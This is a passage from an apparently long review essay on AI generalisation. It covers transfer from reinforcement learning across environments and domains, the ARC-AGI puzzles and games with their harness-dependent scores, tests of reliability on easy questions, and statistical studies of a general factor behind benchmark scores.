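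Much less carried over to other environments. Training raised scores in the practised environment by 15 to 79 points, but average scores in the other four changed by between −3 and +7. The smaller model gained 79 points in the household environment and an average of 5 elsewhere. Practice in a simple grid world cut the larger model's shopping score from 28.6 to 10.3. Each environment has its own commands and way of describing what the agent sees, and some of what the model learns is specific to these.

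In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, a team led from Meta (Liu, Guan and colleagues, 2026) studied which kinds of training environment least harm a model's performance in other environments. They trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters in one of four environments at a time, and its success rate in the others usually fell. After training on household tasks, for example, its success rate at shopping fell from 34.4% to 15.2%. The model had only recently learned to shop, in a short earlier round of reinforcement learning, so it may have forgotten this skill unusually easily.

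Agents' success in other environments fell least when they had trained in environments that gave them a lot of information to read and required long plans. Realism did not seem to matter. Sokoban, an abstract puzzle about pushing boxes, was better training for other environments than the realistic household environment.

With only four environments, such a pattern could easily be a coincidence, so Liu and colleagues deliberately changed one of these properties. They added irrelevant details to the descriptions, such as the colour of a wall, which forced the model to pick out what mattered. After household training with these distractions, the model's success rate at shopping was 23.8%, compared with 15.2% after training without them, but this was still well below the original 34.4%.

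Writing out reasoning step by step mattered even more. In a second set of runs, a model that reasoned in writing during training on household tasks later succeeded at 30.5% of shopping tasks, while one that gave its actions directly succeeded at 1%. Both had become good at household tasks, so testing them only on those tasks would not have shown the difference.

### Office work and software engineering

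Larger models have given more encouraging results. Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents*, trained a Qwen model with 122 billion parameters on 363 office tasks involving spreadsheets, calendars, files and web browsers, but no software engineering. They first trained it to imitate another model's successful attempts, then used reinforcement learning. Its success rate on new office tasks rose from 10% to 27.5%.

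It also got better at software tasks. On SWE-Bench Pro, which tests the ability to modify real programs, its score rose from 20.5% to 26.3%, a gain about a third as large as the one on office tasks. On Terminal-Bench 2, which tests command-line work, its score rose from 44.9% to 47.7%.

The researchers found that the model worked more carefully after training. In a library task, the untrained model produced a list of 44 books, read its own file back and declared the catalogue complete. The trained model compared two views of the data before continuing. In software tasks, the share of attempts that included a formal test also rose, from 37.5% to 73.3%, although the reward did not require tests.

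The evidence comes from a single training run that combined imitation with reinforcement learning, so it doesn't show which one helped. The office tasks also included some command-line work. But the change in testing habits is hard to explain as knowledge of office software, and testing would be useful in almost any job.

A second experiment from the same company, Surge AI, used reinforcement learning alone. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) trained a trillion-parameter model on 1,700 programming tasks and tested it on six outside programming benchmarks. Its scores rose on all six, by 4.7 to 20 points. On a set of 20 projects that take many hours, far longer than anything in its training, it completed five, up from one before the training.

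Small improvements in care can have large effects on such scores. On one of the benchmarks, the untrained model's typical failed attempt passed 86% of the tests for the new feature, so checking one more requirement could turn a failure into a success. The experiment shows transfer to longer projects and unfamiliar software tools, but only within programming.

### How practice in one domain changes another

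Cheng and colleagues explain both transfer and forgetting by supposing that a model first chooses a strategy for a problem and then carries it out. In their theory, reinforcement learning changes which strategies the model prefers, and these preferences affect new problems that the model represents similarly to those it was trained on.

Suppose a model uses algebra on 50% of problems, tries every case on 10% and reasons by analogy on 40%. On the training problems, algebra and trying every case both work, but analogy fails. With enough reinforcement learning, the model stops using analogy and keeps the other two strategies in their original proportion, using algebra on 83% of problems and trying every case on 17%. A model trained instead to imitate a teacher who always tries every case ends up using only that strategy. The table shows how often each model would choose a strategy that works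 on a new task.

| Only strategy that works on the new task | Before training | After reinforcement learning | After imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 50% | 83% | 0% |
| Trying every case | 10% | 17% | 100% |
| Analogy | 40% | 0% | 0% |

The same mathematics training would therefore help with one new task and ruin performance on another. Two models with different initial habits could also change in opposite directions, as Qwen and Gemma did. Imitation is riskier because the model loses working strategies that the teacher happened not to use.

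Cheng and colleagues tested whether real models behave like this by comparing solutions to 240 questions before and after reinforcement learning. The average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, as the theory predicts. However, 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that appeared in none of the untrained model's 16 attempts at that question. Some of these strategies may be new, but one that the untrained model used once in a hundred attempts would usually not appear in 16.

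Shi and colleagues looked for the cause of transfer inside the network. They trained a separate program to describe a model's internal activity using a single list of features, or recurring patterns of activity, that applied both before and after mathematics training. They collected non-mathematical questions that only the trained model answered correctly, and identified the features that were more active in the trained model on all five question sets. They found 50 such features in one Qwen model and 16 in another.

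Switching these features off made the trained models fail 14% to 46% of the selected questions, depending on the model and the question set. Strengthening them in the untrained models, with no further training, made those models answer 12.5% to 56% correctly. The untrained models must already have had much of the knowledge they needed, and reinforcement learning seems to have made them more likely to use it.

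The percentages exaggerate the features' importance because the researchers chose questions that the trained model had got right and the untrained model had got wrong. Switching features off could only lower the trained model's score, and strengthening them could only raise the untrained model's score. The features may also have more to do with answering in the right form than with reasoning. One model scored 20.1% on a five-option common-sense test before mathematics training, no better than guessing, and 50.5% afterwards. The other started at 77.6% and did not improve. Still, the features had effects in the same direction on two further question sets that were not used to select them.

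### Why the results differ, and what they imply for the largest models

Much of the disagreement comes from the models' starting points. Several of the largest gains outside the training domain, including those found by Huan, Yang and Yin, came from models that had only been pre-trained. Xi and Liu started from models that already followed instructions, and found small gains or losses. The first round of practice probably teaches habits that nearly every task needs, such as working through a problem and finishing with a clear answer. Commercial chatbots already have these habits, so they can't gain much from learning them again.

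Transfer also seems to depend on whether the new task rewards the same way of working. Checking results before finishing is useful in both spreadsheets and software, but learning the commands of a simulated kitchen does not help in a shop. Similarly, in the data structure experiments, practising single steps did little to improve performance on tasks that combined them.

It is unclear whether larger models transfer more. Among models with up to 32 billion parameters, Hu and colleagues found that gains grew more with size in the training domain than elsewhere. In Xi's study, the average gain in unfamiliar environments was 3.3 points for the smaller model and 3.4 for the larger. But both studies compared models much smaller than the leading ones. In the FLAN experiments, instruction training helped large models with unfamiliar tasks but hurt small ones. Mehta's office experiment fits a similar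 pattern, although it had no smaller model for comparison.

The range of training tasks probably matters as much as size. Most of these experiments used one training domain to isolate its effects, whereas a company building a general product can train on many. Xi and colleagues got more balanced results by mixing environments. When Yang and colleagues mixed mathematics, science and logic, the model scored 95.4% in logic, compared with 88.1% after logic training alone, and lost only about 2 points in mathematics.

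The small experiments are therefore good evidence that a high score in mathematics doesn't guarantee progress in law, and that learning from its own attempts is less likely to harm a model's other skills than imitating another model. But they are a poor guide to how much a leading model improves at jobs outside its training. Outside researchers can't easily measure this because they don't know which tasks the companies trained on. A company could measure it by leaving every task from one profession out of its reinforcement learning and testing the model on that profession before and after the training.

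## Tests built from unfamiliar tasks

Outside researchers can instead write tasks that are unlikely to resemble anything in a model's training. Chollet proposed such a test in 2019, along with a definition of intelligence. *ARC-AGI Series*, published by ARC Prize, the foundation that now runs his tests, gives the definition as "skill-acquisition efficiency on unknown tasks". Suppose two programs play a new board game equally well, one after a hundred practice games and the other after a million. By Chollet's definition, the first is more intelligent because it needed less experience. On a familiar task, a developer can always raise the score with more training data, so the score is weak evidence of how well the system learns.

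### Grid puzzles

Chollet's original test, now called ARC-AGI-1, consists of puzzles on coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, before and after some change, and then a final "before" grid. The solver must produce the "after" grid.

Here is an easy puzzle, invented as an example. In the first pair, the input is a black grid with three red shapes, made of two, three and five squares. In the output, the five-square shape, which is on the far left, is blue. The rule could be to turn the largest shape blue or to turn the leftmost shape blue. In the second pair, the shape that turns blue is again the largest, with four squares, but it is on the right, so the leftmost rule is wrong. The final grid has shapes of one, six and two squares, so the answer is the same grid with the six-square shape in blue.

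A solver needs only to see touching squares as one object and to count. The next puzzle has a different rule, so remembering this one helps little. Solvers usually get two attempts, and every square has to be right.

Machines did badly on ARC-AGI-1 for years. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), the paper that introduced a harder set of puzzles, reports that the winner of a 2020 competition solved 20% of the hidden puzzles. By early 2024, language models had grown more than 10,000-fold in scale, but the best score was only about 34%. It reached 55.5% later that year. ARC Prize's *Results* now lists several models at 98.5%.

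The harder set, ARC-AGI-2, has the same format. When ARC Prize (2025) released it, at least two people had solved each puzzle within two attempts. The foundation holds a yearly competition in which programs run offline on hidden puzzles, so they can't use a company's model over the internet. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* gives the computing limit as $50 for 120 puzzles. The best entry in 2025 solved 24.03%. Faisal (2026) reported in *ARC Prize 2026* that the winner in December 2026, Yi-Chia Chen, solved 91.25% and that three other teams passed 85%.

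The cost per puzzle also fell. In February 2026 the best system on ARC Prize's verified leaderboard solved 72.9% of a comparable set at $38.99 a puzzle, according to *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026). The competition's cost limit works out at about 42 cents a puzzle. Companies' own models, which face no such limit, score slightly higher than the competition winner, with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 reaching 95.8% in November.

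### Games without rules or a stated goal

The puzzles in ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize released in March 2026, are small games. At each step the agent receives a grid of 64 by 64 squares in up to 16 colours and a list of permitted actions. Nobody tells it which squares form an object, what the actions do or how to win, so it has to find out by playing (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*).

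One game is a maze with guards and moving patrols. A player might try an action, see a small block move, and conclude that they control it. They might learn what a guard does only by running into one. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how OpenAI's model approached this maze when it could write and run code. The model first wrote a program to find routes, then others to handle combat and patrols. It also wrote one that checked its predictions against what happened in the game.

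The score depends on how few actions the agent needs. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and set the baseline for each level at the median number of actions among the people who completed it. An agent gets 100% if it completes every level of every game in no more actions than the baseline. The baseline leaves out people who failed a level, so the average person scores well below 100%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

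*Tycho* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.51% at the launch of ARC-AGI-3, on 55 games that ARC Prize keeps unpublished. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7, the next models from OpenAI and Anthropic. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in July, and Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% later that month. In September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness, the software that feeds a model inputs, keeps its notes and carries out its actions. It scored 99.9% with a harness that uses OpenAI's own features.

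With the second harness, Astra used fewer actions than the human median on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Once a leading model has figured out how a game works, it generally needs about as few actions as a person. ARC Prize had expected AI to continue needing much more trial and error than people to solve the games.

This is close to what Chollet's definition requires, although the action count covers only experience gained inside the game, not what Astra learned in training or what a person learned growing up. The count also excludes financial cost. The run that scored 99.9% cost $18,817, or about $342 a game, while a human tester cost about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each one completed.

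### Which number measures the model

Memory explains most of the gap between 62.7% and 99.9%. The standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface and lets the model write notes to carry forward. When OpenAI examined the harness in July, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and deleted the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. A grid has 4,096 squares, so that limit leaves room for about 42 grids at one character per square. According to *Tycho*, GPT-6.2 Astra later completed the 25 public games in 6,147 actions, about 246 per game. Even a very efficient player therefore loses its early observations long before the end of a game, unless it has written down what mattered.

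The other harness, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter, uses the features that a model's maker designed for long tasks. It keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one action to the next and uses compaction, which condenses a long conversation instead of cutting off its beginning. When OpenAI switched on these two settings for GPT-5.6 Sol, the model no longer had to work out the game afresh at each move. Its score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much text.

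ARC Prize then ran GPT-6 Astra on the unpublished games in both harnesses, at six settings for how much it reasons before acting.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Very high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, points out that Astra scored 34 points higher in the Provider Adapter with no reasoning than in the standard harness at maximum effort. With reasoning switched off, there should be little hidden reasoning to keep, so most of the Provider Adapter's gain at that setting probably comes from a better record of the game. In the standard harness, more effort generally helps, perhaps because the model writes better notes or works out again what it has lost.

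ARC Prize defends the standard harness as a fair way to compare companies, and believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games with it. OpenAI replies that every benchmark result depends on the settings as well as the model. It considers its own settings the better guide to real use because it trains its models to keep their reasoning and sells them with that feature.

Chollet largely accepted this. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he ruled out harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge about its format, but allowed general settings that any customer can use. He acknowledged that this makes comparisons between companies less equal, but thought it acceptable if testers report the settings and the cost. ARC Prize now publishes both scores.

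Schema, a harness built by Zeng and colleagues, shows why Chollet draws a line there. It has the model write each game's workings as a program, test the program against the record of past moves, and use the program to plan its next moves. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games with Schema, 13.3% with the standard harness and 38.3% with OpenAI's settings, using the same weights each time. Schema also had the advantage that games with low scores got a second run at higher effort, and the better result counted. Schema's designers knew what kind of game was coming and had worked out a good way to approach it, so some of the credit for adapting to an unfamiliar task belongs to them.

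The Provider Adapter better predicts how a model will do at a job, because an employer has no reason to switch off a system's memory. The standard harness is useful for comparing models on equal terms. It is a mistake to compare a score from one with a score from the other. Constantin notes that many people compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. ARC Prize lists the same two results in one column of its table without naming the harness. OpenAI's score on the standard harness still rose from 7.8% to 62.7% in under two months, so the change of harness accounts for less than half of the apparent jump.

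By December the gap had narrowed for OpenAI but not closed. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with the Provider Adapter, the first model to do so, and 70.3% without it, according to Faisal. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% with it and 49.8% without it. Claude Fable 5.2 had the best result in the standard harness, 81.2%, so the choice of harness also changes which company comes first.

### How an offline entry works

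*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 87.22% on ARC-AGI-2 and 75.56% on ARC-AGI-3 on the competition's public leaderboards. The system is built on Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open model with 176 billion parameters.

To solve a grid puzzle, several independent agents write and test programs that turn the "before" grids into the "after" grids. In the invented puzzle, a program that turns the leftmost shape blue would pass on the first pair but fail on the second, so its agent would have to try something else. Another agent, the refiner, inspects the solutions and revises the proposed answers.

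In the games, each agent tests a guess about the rules by making a short series of moves. It keeps files of the rules it has confirmed, the guesses it has ruled out and any scripts worth using again. These files remain available when the conversation grows too long for the model to hold, so they serve the same purpose as OpenAI's compaction. Everything the agent learns about a game is in these files and its current conversation, and its weights do not change to suit the game.

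Much of the work went into making the model fit on the competition's hardware. The competition allowed four modest graphics chips for twelve hours on the puzzles, and one larger chip for nine hours on the games. The model's 176 billion parameters would take up 352 gigabytes at the usual 16 bits per weight, or 66 gigabytes at three bits. Frieder removed some parts of the network, stored many of the remaining weights in three bits, and trained the compressed model to make up for the loss. One submission in each track also used weights improved by reinforcement learning. Frieder concludes that no single component accounts for the scores.

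The final ranking used other hidden games, and its winner, Tufa Labs, scored 72.56%. These competition results are less spectacular than Astra's, but they are better evidence that a system can handle tasks new to both it and its developer, as Chollet's stricter standard requires. The developer knows the format, but ARC Prize (2026) points out that nobody can memorise the hidden games.

### Practice on similar puzzles

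Knowing the format can help a great deal. A program can generate practice puzzles in almost any quantity, and *TraceViT* (2026) trains small networks to solve the grids using 400,000 generated examples for ARC-AGI-1 and 877,962 for ARC-AGI-2. Mithil Vakde trained a small transformer from scratch in an hour and a half, and it scored 44% on ARC-AGI-1 but only 7% on ARC-AGI-2. He writes in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* that every concept needed for the evaluation puzzles also appears in the training puzzles. If he is right, ARC-AGI-1 tests whether a system can recombine familiar concepts, and success at it is not evidence about tasks unlike any in training.

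Some large models had evidently been exposed to the puzzles during training. A language model receives the grids as numbers, each standing for a colour. *ARC Prize 2025 refinement loops drive AI reasoning progress* (2025), a summary of the foundation's own analysis, reports that models matched the numbers to the right colours without being told the mapping. Matching the colours isn't enough to solve a hidden puzzle, but it shows that the training data included ARC material, and the models had probably had some practice on such puzzles.

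Quite narrow systems can also solve some of these puzzles. In the 2026 competition, a model with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on ARC-AGI-2's public leaderboard. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger describe a program with no neural network that solves 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. It searches for a short program that reproduces the examples, guided by pattern-matchers they wrote. Much of that 13% reflects what Case and Danger knew about such puzzles, so a middling score on ARC-AGI-2 is weak evidence of a machine's general competence.

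The objection has less force against ARC-AGI-3, because each game has its own rules. Developers did have time to prepare, since GPT-6 Astra came out more than five months after the full release in March 2026, and the technical paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that researchers had early access to the test, with three public games. Outsiders can't rule out that developers generated thousands of practice games in that time. Such practice could teach an agent to try one action at a time, note what changed, and plan only when its predictions hold, but it would not reveal the rules of an unpublished game. An agent that uses this method on a game it has never seen is generalising, though perhaps only to other games. Xi and colleagues found that agents trained in one simulated environment improved a great deal there but little elsewhere.

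### Puzzles and jobs

ARC-AGI-3 comes closer than earlier tests to the real task of learning how an unfamiliar machine works by trying it, as in the example of a new laboratory instrument that no text describes. But an action in one of its games has the same effect every time, and the agent can see when it has reached a new level. A real instrument gives noisy readings and can break. In other real tasks, such as a chief executive's decisions, people may disagree about whether the result was good.

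ARC Prize concedes most of this, saying that the games have fixed workings and definite goals and do not represent the complexity of the real world. It does not claim that Astra is AGI. This fits what Chollet said when the test was new. Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* reports his view that any rapid improvement in the scores would be real progress towards AGI, which is a weaker claim than saying a perfect score would mean AGI had arrived.

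Solvers built around a model raise a similar doubt. The company Poetiq has a system that directs a language model to write, run and correct a program for each grid puzzle. One observer told Poetiq that this might not transfer to real applications. Poetiq answered that the solver is specialised but the system behind it is meant for general use, according to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization*. Both may be right, since the method works wherever there are examples to check a program against, but many jobs provide none.

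The next test, ARC-AGI-4, is meant to cover part of what is missing. ARC Prize plans to release it in the first quarter of 2027, and Faisal reports that it will target the "invention gap", meaning tasks that require new ideas, not just known ones. ARC Prize accepts that AI can already work through open problems once someone has stated them formally.

ARC Prize built its earlier tests from tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI, and proposed that AGI will have arrived when no such tasks are left. Testing for invention may mean giving up this useful feature, because inventing something is hard for most people too. A machine could fail ARC-AGI-4 and still do nearly everyone's job better than they do.

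### Easy questions asked again and again

Most jobs need reliability far more often than invention. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested reliability with 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them, or what colour the third letter of each word in a neon sign is.

The researchers, who work at Google, arranged the questions in 136 families of four, each with one original question and three variants that change details such as names or layout but call for the same skill. They asked each of 18 models every question six times and calculated two main scores. The first is the chance that a single answer is right. The second is the chance that a model gets all sixteen answers right when it answers each of a family's four questions four times.

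Suppose a model answers each of the four questions in a family six times. It gets three of them right every time and the fourth right five times, so 23 of its 24 answers, or 96%, are correct. There are 15 ways to choose four of the six answers to the fourth question, and only 5 of them leave out the wrong one, so the model's score for the whole family is 5/15, or 33%.

The five best models got 96% to 98% of single answers right, but averaged 86% on whole families. GPT-6.2 Astra was the most consistent, at 92.4%. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind it on single answers and 29.4 points behind on families. Across all models, about half the shortfall came from questions a model got wrong every time, and the rest from questions it got right only sometimes.

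These figures do not show that the models are less reliable than people. Human testers answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, a lower score than the best models', even though the researchers had kept only questions that at least three of four people could solve. Nobody asked the testers the same question repeatedly, but if their mistakes were independent, they would get all sixteen answers right only about 21% of the time. The true figure is probably higher, because mistakes tend to cluster on particular questions. The same calculation for GPT-6.2 Astra gives 70%, while its actual figure is 92.4%.

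The questions are also a biased sample, since the researchers kept only those that at least one earlier model had got wrong. The benchmark therefore doesn't measure how often a model fails at everyday requests, and is more useful for studying the kinds of mistakes models make. About 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading a picture, for instance by miscounting objects or misjudging a direction. More reasoning did little to reduce these errors. When Gemini 4 Carbon went from low to high effort, its family score rose from 55% to 97.5% on mathematical and rule-following questions, but only from 67% to 70% on vision.

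Another 8% of the wrong answers are more directly relevant to generalisation. In these, the model either accepted a false premise or answered a familiar version of the question and missed what the researchers had changed, for example by giving the textbook solution to a well-known riddle whose key condition was different. Variants can also be harder than they look. In one family of questions about spatial relations, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant but had little trouble with the other three questions.

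Across 19 kinds of question, those that people found easier tended to be harder for models (the correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64). Human testers did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. Counting objects and reading text in pictures were among the easiest tasks for people and among the hardest for models. The researchers chose the questions to make models fail, which may exaggerate the pattern. Even so, employers can't assume that a model that succeeds at a task people find hard will also manage tasks people find easy.

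## Statistical studies of whether one general ability lies behind benchmark scores

The idea that one general ability underlies success at many tasks comes from human intelligence testing. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and proposed that a single ability, g, causes this. Later research confirmed the pattern in many populations, but psychologists still disagree about its cause (Krakauer, 2026, *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*).

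The pattern consists of correlations, which run from −1 (the best on one test are the worst on the other) through 0 (no relation) to 1. Researchers often summarise many correlations with the first principal component. This is the weighted sum of test scores that captures as much as possible of the variance, meaning the differences between test-takers. If K tests all correlate with one another at r, the first component's share of the variance is

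(1 + (K − 1)r) / K

Five unrelated tests give 20%, and five tests that correlate at 0.5 give 60%. In people, the share is typically 40% to 60%.

A large first component doesn't prove that a single ability exists. In 1916 Godfrey Thomson pointed out that tests also correlate if they draw on overlapping sets of small abilities. Suppose people have 100 independent skills and each test uses 60 of them, picked at random. Two tests then share 36 skills on average, so their scores correlate at about 36/60, or 0.6, even though no skill is general.

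Researchers look for a general factor in AI by treating models as test-takers and benchmarks as tests. The argument about jobs depends on something like this factor, because its first two premises describe general competence as a quantity that can rise.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Most models have been tested on only some benchmarks, and old benchmarks can't distinguish between new models once they all score near 100%. The research group Epoch AI addresses both problems by fitting one statistical model to all the scores. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, the resulting Epoch Capabilities Index combines 41 benchmarks.

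The current formula, given in Epoch AI's *Methodology*, is

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is the benchmark's slope, which sets how quickly scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%.

WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but WeirdML has a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21. For a model with a capability of 150, a(C − D) on ARC-AGI is 0.21 × 4.6, or 0.966, which gives an expected score of 72%. A model with a capability of 140 should score about 24%. On WeirdML, the same two models should score 59% and 39%, a much smaller difference, because WeirdML's slope is shallower.

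Epoch AI runs this calculation in reverse to find the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the scores at once. Suppose one model has taken only ARC-AGI and scored 72%, while another has taken only WeirdML and scored 39%. If other models have taken both tests, their results show how the two benchmarks compare, and the formula puts the first model at about 150 and the second at about 140. In practice, the index includes a model only if at least four of its scores are between 10% and 90%, because scores near either end give little information. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch AI fixes them by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

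The formula assumes that each model has a single capability, an assumption Epoch AI itself calls over-simplified. Evidence for a general factor has to come from how well one number per model reproduces the scores and how closely the benchmarks agree. The existence of the index is not evidence, because the formula would produce one even if models had many unrelated abilities.

### How closely benchmarks agree

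Different benchmarks rank models in fairly similar orders. Epoch AI compared the rankings from pairs of benchmarks, using the models tested on both, and found a median rank correlation of 0.73. With five models, moving the third-best to first place and leaving the rest in order gives a rank correlation of 0.7, so the rankings from a typical pair differ by about that much. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two on coding, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. Some pairs had as few as five models in common, so the correlations for individual pairs are rough.

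Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports a principal component analysis of the data behind the index. The first component explained about half the variance. The benchmarks that contributed most to it ranged from graduate-level science to computer-aided design, but all had positive weights of similar size, from 0.19 to 0.30. The analysis filled in many missing scores using the five most similar models, which may have made the data look more orderly than they are.

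The second component, which Epoch AI named "Claudiness", was small and only borderline significant. It gave positive weights to tasks in which a model operates a computer or works through many steps, and negative weights to video, visual physics and very hard mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

Other studies have also found a dominant factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models on 10 benchmarks, and a single factor accounted for 75% of the variance. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, found that one factor accounted for 66% in 591 models on 12 tests. These shares are not directly comparable because they depend on the number of tests. If every pair of tests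 has a correlation of 0.5, the first component accounts for 63% of the variance with four tests but 51% with forty.

Ilić and Gignac preferred to call their factor "achievement" rather than general intelligence. Their tests were more alike than those in a human intelligence test, which include both spatial and verbal problems, and similar tests correlate more strongly. The word "achievement" describes what a model has learned and leaves open how well it would learn something new. Chollet makes the same distinction between skill and the ability to acquire it.

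### Release dates and model size

Combining models from different years inflates the correlations between benchmarks. Suppose one model from 2020 scores 10 in mathematics and 14 in writing, and another scores 14 in mathematics and 10 in writing. Two models from 2025 have the same pattern, but each score is 70 points higher. In each year, the model that is better at mathematics is worse at writing, so the correlation is −1. Across all four models it is 0.99, because the 70-point rise over five years is much larger than the 4-point differences between models from the same year. Similarly, shoe size would correlate with vocabulary among schoolchildren aged 5 to 15, because both increase with age.

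Epoch AI warns about this effect in its own figures. One of its benchmarks has results for models from 2019 to 2025, and nearly any other test would rank models so far apart in the same order. Another covers only models released since December 2024, so their ranking can vary more from one benchmark to another.

Krakauer measured how much of the general factor comes from the passage of time. For 19 models with scores on the same five benchmarks, the first component accounted for 90% of the variance. He then subtracted from each score the value that a linear trend predicted for the model's release date, which left how far the model was ahead of or behind its contemporaries. The first component's share fell to 77%, and all ten correlations between benchmarks were still positive, averaging 0.71. At least on these five tests, the general improvement of models over time therefore explains only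 part of the correlation between scores.

Model size is another likely cause, since companies release small and large models at the same time. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, linked about 40% of the variation in scores to size across thousands of models on a public leaderboard for open-weight models. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the dominant factor in such data is largely a stand-in for the number of parameters. Kearns's statistical model, which separates size from ability, removed the dominant factor and predicted scores on left-out benchmarks better than a method based on principal components.

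A factor that mostly tracks model size is a problem for Kearns, who wanted to identify particular abilities, but less so for the argument about jobs. If making a model larger improves nearly everything it does, general competence is real and has a known cause. But developers usually train larger models on more text, which also covers more subjects, so a link with size doesn't show whether a model became better at unfamiliar tasks or had simply seen more tasks in training. Hardy and colleagues also found that as models get larger, they can improve on one benchmark while getting worse on another.

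### Studies that find more than one ability

Hardy and colleagues used answers to individual questions to compare six possible structures. In one, each benchmark measured a separate, unrelated ability, and in another, one general ability explained everything the benchmarks had in common. They adopted a third, in which each score reflects a general ability plus an ability specific to that benchmark.

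The researchers tested these structures by predicting answers they had left out. Given one correct and one incorrect answer, predictions from a single general ability rated the correct one as more likely 90% of the time, compared with 95% for the combined structure. Predictions from entirely separate abilities also reached 95%, but that structure was the worst at explaining why the benchmarks correlate. A general factor therefore helps explain the correlations, but it adds little to predictions about a benchmark once a model's record on that benchmark is available. This gives employers a reason to look at a model's results on similar work before its score on an overall index.

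Krakauer thinks the general factor has been weakening. He grouped models by release date and analysed their scores on four benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and programming. The first component accounted for 92% of the variance among models released from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% among those released in the next six months, and 64% among later ones. By that last period, companies had begun to sell models trained to reason at length before answering. He takes the decline as a sign that models are becoming more specialised.

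The samples are too small to establish a decline. The first of these periods had eight models, the second seven and the last four, and Krakauer calls the results provisional. With four models and four benchmarks, the first component would often explain more than half the variance even if the scores were unrelated.

He also removed the general factor from the five-benchmark data and found that most of the remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. He takes this as evidence of specialisation hidden by the general factor. But removing a factor to which five tests contribute almost equally would by itself produce an average of about −0.25, because what remains of the scores nearly cancels out. It is more informative that competition mathematics still went together with graduate-level science, and school arithmetic with programming.

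Studies disagree about how many factors lie behind benchmark scores. Maimon, Cohen and colleagues, in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, found that a small number of factors captured most of the structure in the scores of 60 models on 44 benchmarks. The ADeLe Team, who developed a rival way to describe models' abilities, list earlier analyses that found one, two and three factors. They attribute the disagreement to factor analysis, which can detect an ability only if test-takers differ in it. It therefore misses any ability that every current model has or that every current model lacks. The set of models also changes every few months, while human abilities have a stable structure.

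This weakness matters for jobs. If no model could learn a firm's unwritten habits over several months, for instance, every model would fail at jobs that depend on those habits, yet a general factor could still account for nearly all the differences between models.

ADeLe avoids the problem by defining 18 abilities in advance, including attention, several kinds of reasoning, and knowledge of different sciences. It rates how much of each ability a question requires, then records the level up to which a model usually succeeds. If a question requires level 4 in chemistry and a model tends to fail above level 3, the model will probably get it wrong. The team tested such predictions on tasks left out of the fitting. Given one question that a model answered correctly and one that it got wrong, the method gave the first a higher chance of success 73% to 85% of the time, depending on the model. This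 was only slightly below the 78% to 88% for familiar tasks.

This result is useful evidence that a detailed profile of a model's abilities can predict its performance on new tasks. But the strongest of the 15 models tested was OpenAI's o1, from 2024, and a task left out of the fitting may still have been in a model's training data. The result is also compatible with a general factor, because all 18 abilities could improve together.

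### Why people and models rank differently

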